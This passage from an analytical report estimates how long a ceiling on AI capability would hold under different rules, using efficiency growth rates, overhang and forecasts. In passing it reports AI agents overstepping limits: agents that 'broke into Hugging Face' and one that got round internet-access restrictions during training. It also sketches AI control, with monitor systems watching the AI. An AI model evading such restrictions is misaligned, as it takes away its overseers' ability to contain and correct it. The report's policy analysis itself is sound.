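Neither approach keeps capability flat for long. Davidson's version openly allows it to drift upward, while Plan A holds it down more firmly but risks a faster rise if the plan breaks down.

### Whether human level is a hard place to stop

Michael Dickens, who wants AI development to stop as soon as possible, argued in July 2026 that pausing AI at human level would be harder than pausing it earlier. Two of his reasons are relevant to whether AI paused at that level would stay there.

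Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies would have more to gain from building more capable systems and more money to lobby with. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and Dickens expects it to be better at capability research because gains there are easier to measure. Research that once needed a team of specialists might then need only one person in a garage, which would make secret work harder to find.

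The point about measurement fits the evidence well, since today's systems do best on tasks with a quick, exact score. The argument about a garage project is less convincing, because an AI workforce needs chips. If governments could find 98.5 percent of them, a garage project would have little AI labour and could run few experiments. The danger grows as algorithms improve and the same work needs fewer chips.

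Dickens mentions an important argument against his own view. Many people already dislike AI, and they may dislike it much more if it takes their jobs, which could give a pause support it lacks today. That might make a pause at human level easier to start, but it would do less about the AIs already doing research under the ceiling, a problem an earlier pause would largely avoid.

### Progress without large training runs

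In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a pause on giant models would probably backfire if the path to transformative AI lies outside large language models. He thinks a brain does fewer calculations per second than one good AI chip, so better algorithms might need no more training compute than GPT-4 did, and perhaps far less. A cap on size would also make it cheaper to reach the frontier, because models there would be smaller. More researchers could then compete to improve algorithms.

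The usual reply is that having fewer large training runs also slows progress on algorithms. Some methods show their value only at large scale, AI companies pay for research with profits from large models, and weaker models help researchers less. Byrnes listed these points himself and was not confident about how the considerations on each side balance out.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports part of the reply with figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer helped as much as multiplying compute by about 6 in runs of 10^15 operations, and by about 28 in runs of 10^17. A secret project with few chips would therefore gain much less from such an invention than a large company would.

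But a sixfold gain is easy to notice, and 10^15 operations is only a ten-billionth of a run of 10^25, so researchers limited to tiny models could still have discovered the transformer. Dependence on scale is better evidence that a small project couldn't fully exploit a new algorithm than that nobody would find one. A defender of Plan A, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argues instead that sudden leaps that work with far less compute than the frontier have historically been rare, but having many more AI researchers could change that rate.

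The AI Futures Project says it is an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress. It says governments might have to limit total compute if the slowdown is not enough.

### Safety research that raises capability

People want a plateau so they can do safety research, but some of that research makes AI more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models better behaved and also turned them into useful assistants. Iterated amplification, which also came from safety research, is a possible way to train models beyond human level.

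Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable" and that it may be impossible for alignment research to flourish while capability research is on hold. She pointed out that researchers had no general AI system to study before 2020, and she thinks the mostly theoretical work of those years achieved very little.

This argument is stronger against the pause proposed in 2023 than against one at human level. Researchers under a later ceiling would have very capable systems to study. Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. And a lot of safety work does not try to improve the model. Plan A relies at first on "control", which means keeping AI systems in secure data centres, having other AI systems watch them and paying people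 to look for ways out. Improvements in security and monitoring do little to make the model more intelligent.

Work that teaches a model to do what people want is harder to separate from work that makes it more capable. Even a small overlap could matter if the AI workforce is large. Suppose AI gives a company 100 times its previous research labour, the company puts all of it into safety, and 1 percent of the work also improves capability. That 1 percent is as much labour as the company's whole research staff provided before.

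A government could allow this research but forbid companies from using the results in stronger models. AI would then stay at human level for longer, but each unused result would add to the overhang.

### What the company pauses of 2026 can show

Leading AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations. In late September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

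These decisions are evidence that a company can stop valuable work quickly when it sees a specific danger, even when it has strong competitors. They are weak evidence that a ceiling would hold, because the companies were responding to security failures rather than to a level of capability, and each chose what to stop and when to restart.

The August pauses were also too short to test whether capability would stay level. At its recent pace, the best ECI score rises by only about half a point in two weeks. A company whose compute quadruples each year adds about 5 percent in that time, so hardly any overhang builds up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster in October than before late 2025, so the company's pause had no obvious effect.

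OpenAI's September pause could be more informative because it covered tool use, which AI systems need to do research. Comparing OpenAI's figures for agent hours and experiments before and during the pause would give some idea of how much its research slows when people work without their most capable agents.

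## Working out how long a given ceiling would hold

A ceiling fails when AI rises further above expert level than the rule was meant to allow. Estimating how long that would take requires choosing a margin and working out how fast capability would grow under the rule. The times below are calculations from published growth rates, and none of the researchers cited offers them as forecasts.

### Choosing the margin

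A tenfold gain in effective compute is a convenient margin to use. At 6.5 points per natural log unit, it adds about 15 points on the ECI, close to the 16-point gap that Cunningham and colleagues find between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An expert-level system that improved by that much would probably be well beyond most experts.

Any such margin is still a choice, because no test identifies the point where AI leaves the human range, and AI exceeds that range in some skills long before others. A government worried about cyberattacks might tolerate only a threefold gain, while one worried only about broad superintelligence might accept a hundredfold one. Compared with a tenfold gain at the same steady growth rate, a threefold gain takes slightly less than half as long, and a hundredfold gain takes twice as long.

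Effective compute is also a crude measure. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that the measure does not distinguish between achieving existing abilities with less compute and improving the best systems. Matching last year's model with a tenth of the compute therefore doesn't guarantee that a full-sized run would gain 15 points.

### A cap on the largest training run

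If training compute is fixed, effective compute grows only through better algorithms. When efficiency improves g-fold each year, a tenfold gain takes

years = ln 10 / ln g

At 1.5 times a year, the rate for small-scale research, this gives 2.303/0.405, or about 5.7 years. At 3 times a year, the 2024 estimate for pretraining, it gives 25 months. At 6 times a year, the later estimate from Ho and colleagues, it gives 15 months.

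The longest of these times is probably too long for a cap near today's frontier, because the rate of 1.5 times a year describes very small models. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, which would give 30 months. Matching an old model is easier than improving the best one, so this is only weak evidence about the frontier, but it suggests that 1.5 times a year is a low estimate even for modest models.

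The shortest time may be an underestimate. The least certain step in the sixfold estimate is converting capability into compute, and setting the margin at one year of recent frontier progress avoids it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which 0.297 came from better algorithms. Under a cap, only the gain from algorithms would continue, so a year's progress would take 0.55/0.297 years, or about 22 months. Their range for that gain, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, gives 13 months to five and a half years.

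All these rates come mostly from years when AI did little of the research. METR's study of Anthropic implies that, by October 2026, AI had sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.6. If AI sped up algorithmic progress by the same factor, the times would fall from 5.7 years to 3.5, from 25 months to 16 and from 15 months to 10.

### Adding better use of finished models

Suppose developers also find prompts, tools and scaffolds that improve performance as much as five times the training compute would. Algorithms then need to provide only a twofold gain. That takes 21 months if algorithms improve 1.5 times a year, 8 months at 3 times a year and 5 months at 6 times a year. The one-off gain shortens the wait by 70 percent at every rate, because a fivefold gain is 70 percent of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

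A fivefold gain matters only if it arrives before the ceiling would have failed anyway, which is month 25 at a growth rate of 3 times a year. If developers find these methods within the first 8 months, the ceiling fails in month 8. If they find them in month 18, it fails in month 18. A fivefold gain across all skills is also a generous assumption, since most methods help with only some tasks.

### Freezing research compute as well

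A stricter rule could also fix the amount of compute that companies use for research. That would remove two sources of growth: extra chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Companies could still hire people, choose their experiments better and write software that runs more AI researchers on the same chips.

Nobody can say how much such a freeze would slow progress, because nobody knows how well labour can replace compute. An example gives some idea. Suppose people do all the research, and research effort is labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3). Before the freeze, labour, compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year. After it, only labour keeps growing, so research effort grows 1.44-fold a year. If λ and β in the growth law are both 1, efficiency after t years is

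A = 3^(1 + t/3) − 2

With the freeze, a tenfold gain takes 45 months instead of 25. But a twofold gain takes 9 months instead of 8, so the freeze adds little time if research has to supply only a twofold gain and better use of finished models supplies the rest. The slowdown builds gradually because existing research staff and chips keep producing improvements. If companies also stopped hiring, the tenfold gain would take about eight years and the twofold gain 11 months.

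AI systems that do research could undo much of this delay. Progress accelerates in about half of Tadepalli's simulations even though compute and human staff stay fixed. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, but 45 months is still not a safe estimate once AI does most of the research.

### Halting capability research

A ban on capability research, if companies obeyed it, would also stop them developing new algorithms. Users could still get more out of finished models by discovering new methods themselves. A general fivefold gain is worth about 10 ECI points, so it would not cross a 15-point margin on its own.

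The rest would have to come from leaks in the ban. For instance, safety research might accidentally make models more capable, or a secret project might continue the forbidden work. No one has measured how much such leaks would add. If they made algorithms 10 percent more efficient each year, the remaining twofold gain would take about seven years. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 2.6 years. Both percentages are invented, and they show only that even a ban with small leaks might not hold the ceiling for a decade.

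The table gives the results for all three rules. Each rule includes the restrictions in the rows above it.

| Rule | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to a tenfold gain | Time if better use supplies a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training run | 1.5× | 5.7 years | 21 months |
| Cap on the largest training run | 3× | 25 months | 8 months |
| Cap on the largest training run | 6× | 15 months | 5 months |
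| Research compute frozen, people do the research | 3× at first, then falling | 45 months | 9 months |
| Research compute frozen, AI does most of the research | Unknown | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Capability research halted | Unknown, from leaks only | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

### Which assumption matters most

Under a cap on the largest run, how long the ceiling holds depends most on the yearly efficiency gain, as long as people still do much of the research. If efficiency triples each year, the ceiling holds for 25 months. A sixfold yearly gain would shorten that by 10 months, while a 1.5-fold gain would lengthen it by 43. With efficiency still tripling each year, the ceiling would hold for 12 months if the margin were a threefold gain and 50 months if it were a hundredfold gain. The full fivefold gain from better use of finished models would shorten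 the original 25 months by about 18, and a 1.6-fold speed-up from AI would shorten it by 9.

Tadepalli finds that the efficiency rate also matters most for whether progress accelerates. Progress accelerated in none of his simulations when that rate was in the slowest fifth of his range, but in 85 percent of them when it was in the fastest fifth.

Full automation of research could matter even more, since Davidson and Houlden's median case implies a tenfold gain in about three months.

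### Common mistakes

Growth that slows down can still cross a margin, so an r below 1 does not prove that a ceiling is safe, although some people treat it as proof. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, yet chess programs far surpassed the best human players, with help from faster hardware.

Another mistake is to treat overlapping gains as separate, which makes a ceiling look weaker than it is. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would cross a tenfold margin if multiplied together, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold, which would not. The times in the last column of the table could be too short for the same reason. If half of the fivefold gain, on a logarithmic scale, were already included in the yearly rate, the ceiling would last 16 months instead of 8 at a rate of 3 times a year.

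A rate measured while training runs were growing also might not continue after they stopped growing. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which took more compute to reach. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms add the same amount of capability whatever the size of the run, and leave testing this to future work. If the gains are larger in bigger runs, their sixfold rate is too high for a developer whose runs stay the same size.

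### Signs that a plateau is failing

The most direct sign of drift is rising scores while the largest training run stays the same size. At 6.5 ECI points per log unit, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds about 1.8 points every three months, which careful testing might detect. A 1.5-fold yearly gain adds only 0.7 points over the same period, less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so slow drift could look like noise for a year or more.

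Evaluators also need several kinds of test. Epoch AI found that on three measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so evaluators could not tell from the scores which change was responsible. Some skills also have no test, and evaluators can't score a model that a company keeps to itself.

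A second sign would be a rise in how much each ECI point adds to research output. The recent figure is about 9 percent, and a rise towards Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 percent would be a serious warning. But that threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year, and it would be only about 9 percent if efficiency grew sixfold. The figure also doesn't measure ordinary drift, which could make a ceiling fail even if each point added no more to research than before.

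Research output is also hard to measure, and staff surveys have probably exaggerated it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how fast algorithms become more efficient and what share of research contributions comes from AI systems. They note that current reporting rules either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report.

Companies may also spend a growing share of their research compute on running AI agents. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to that input's effect on research. A share of 20 percent would mean that 1 percent more AI labour raised research effort by 0.2 percent. In practice, the share reflects managers' beliefs about those effects, which may be wrong. The 100-fold increase that OpenAI reported is also hard to interpret without the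 starting point, because it could have taken the share from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

Spending can grow without producing much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. The share can also stay flat while AI labour grows if better software makes agents cheaper to run.

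### How this compares with forecasts

Published forecasts mostly concern acceleration or automation, so none gives the chance that a ceiling would hold. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

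The forecasters were asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If training compute grew fourfold a year over those six years and efficiency threefold, effective compute rose about 3 million-fold. Repeating that in two years would mean growing about 1,700-fold each year, and at that rate a tenfold margin would last less than four months. A ceiling could therefore fail even if growth were far slower than the pace the forecasters thought unlikely.

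The question also counted growth in physical compute, which a cap would restrict. But both groups thought this growth was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected any rapid acceleration to come mainly from post-training, most of which a cap on the largest run might not affect. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so the groups mostly agreed about what would follow. METR calls the findings only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey is also more than a year old.

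In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives about a 60 percent chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30 percent for 2027. Jack Clark works at Anthropic but says he relied mainly on public information. He argues that most AI progress comes from routine engineering, which AI already does well, and that progress may not need radical new ideas. He cites a test in which AI systems fine-tune small models. As of April 2026, the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions that human researchers trained.

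Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. This fits Clark's forecast, but Clark is a co-author, so it is not fully independent support.

Clark's event could happen without breaking a ceiling. A model might train a successor no better than itself, or it might need a larger training run than the rule allows. A ceiling could also fail before the event, if human researchers with AI assistants kept improving algorithms.

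The estimate closest to the question of a ceiling is in Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He put the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, at roughly 65 percent. His best guess was that it would last until software had improved 100- to 1,000-fold, far more than a tenfold margin. The estimate is three years old and doesn't include a date. The other 35 percent includes cases where software keeps improving at a slowing rate, so it is not the chance that a ceiling would hold.
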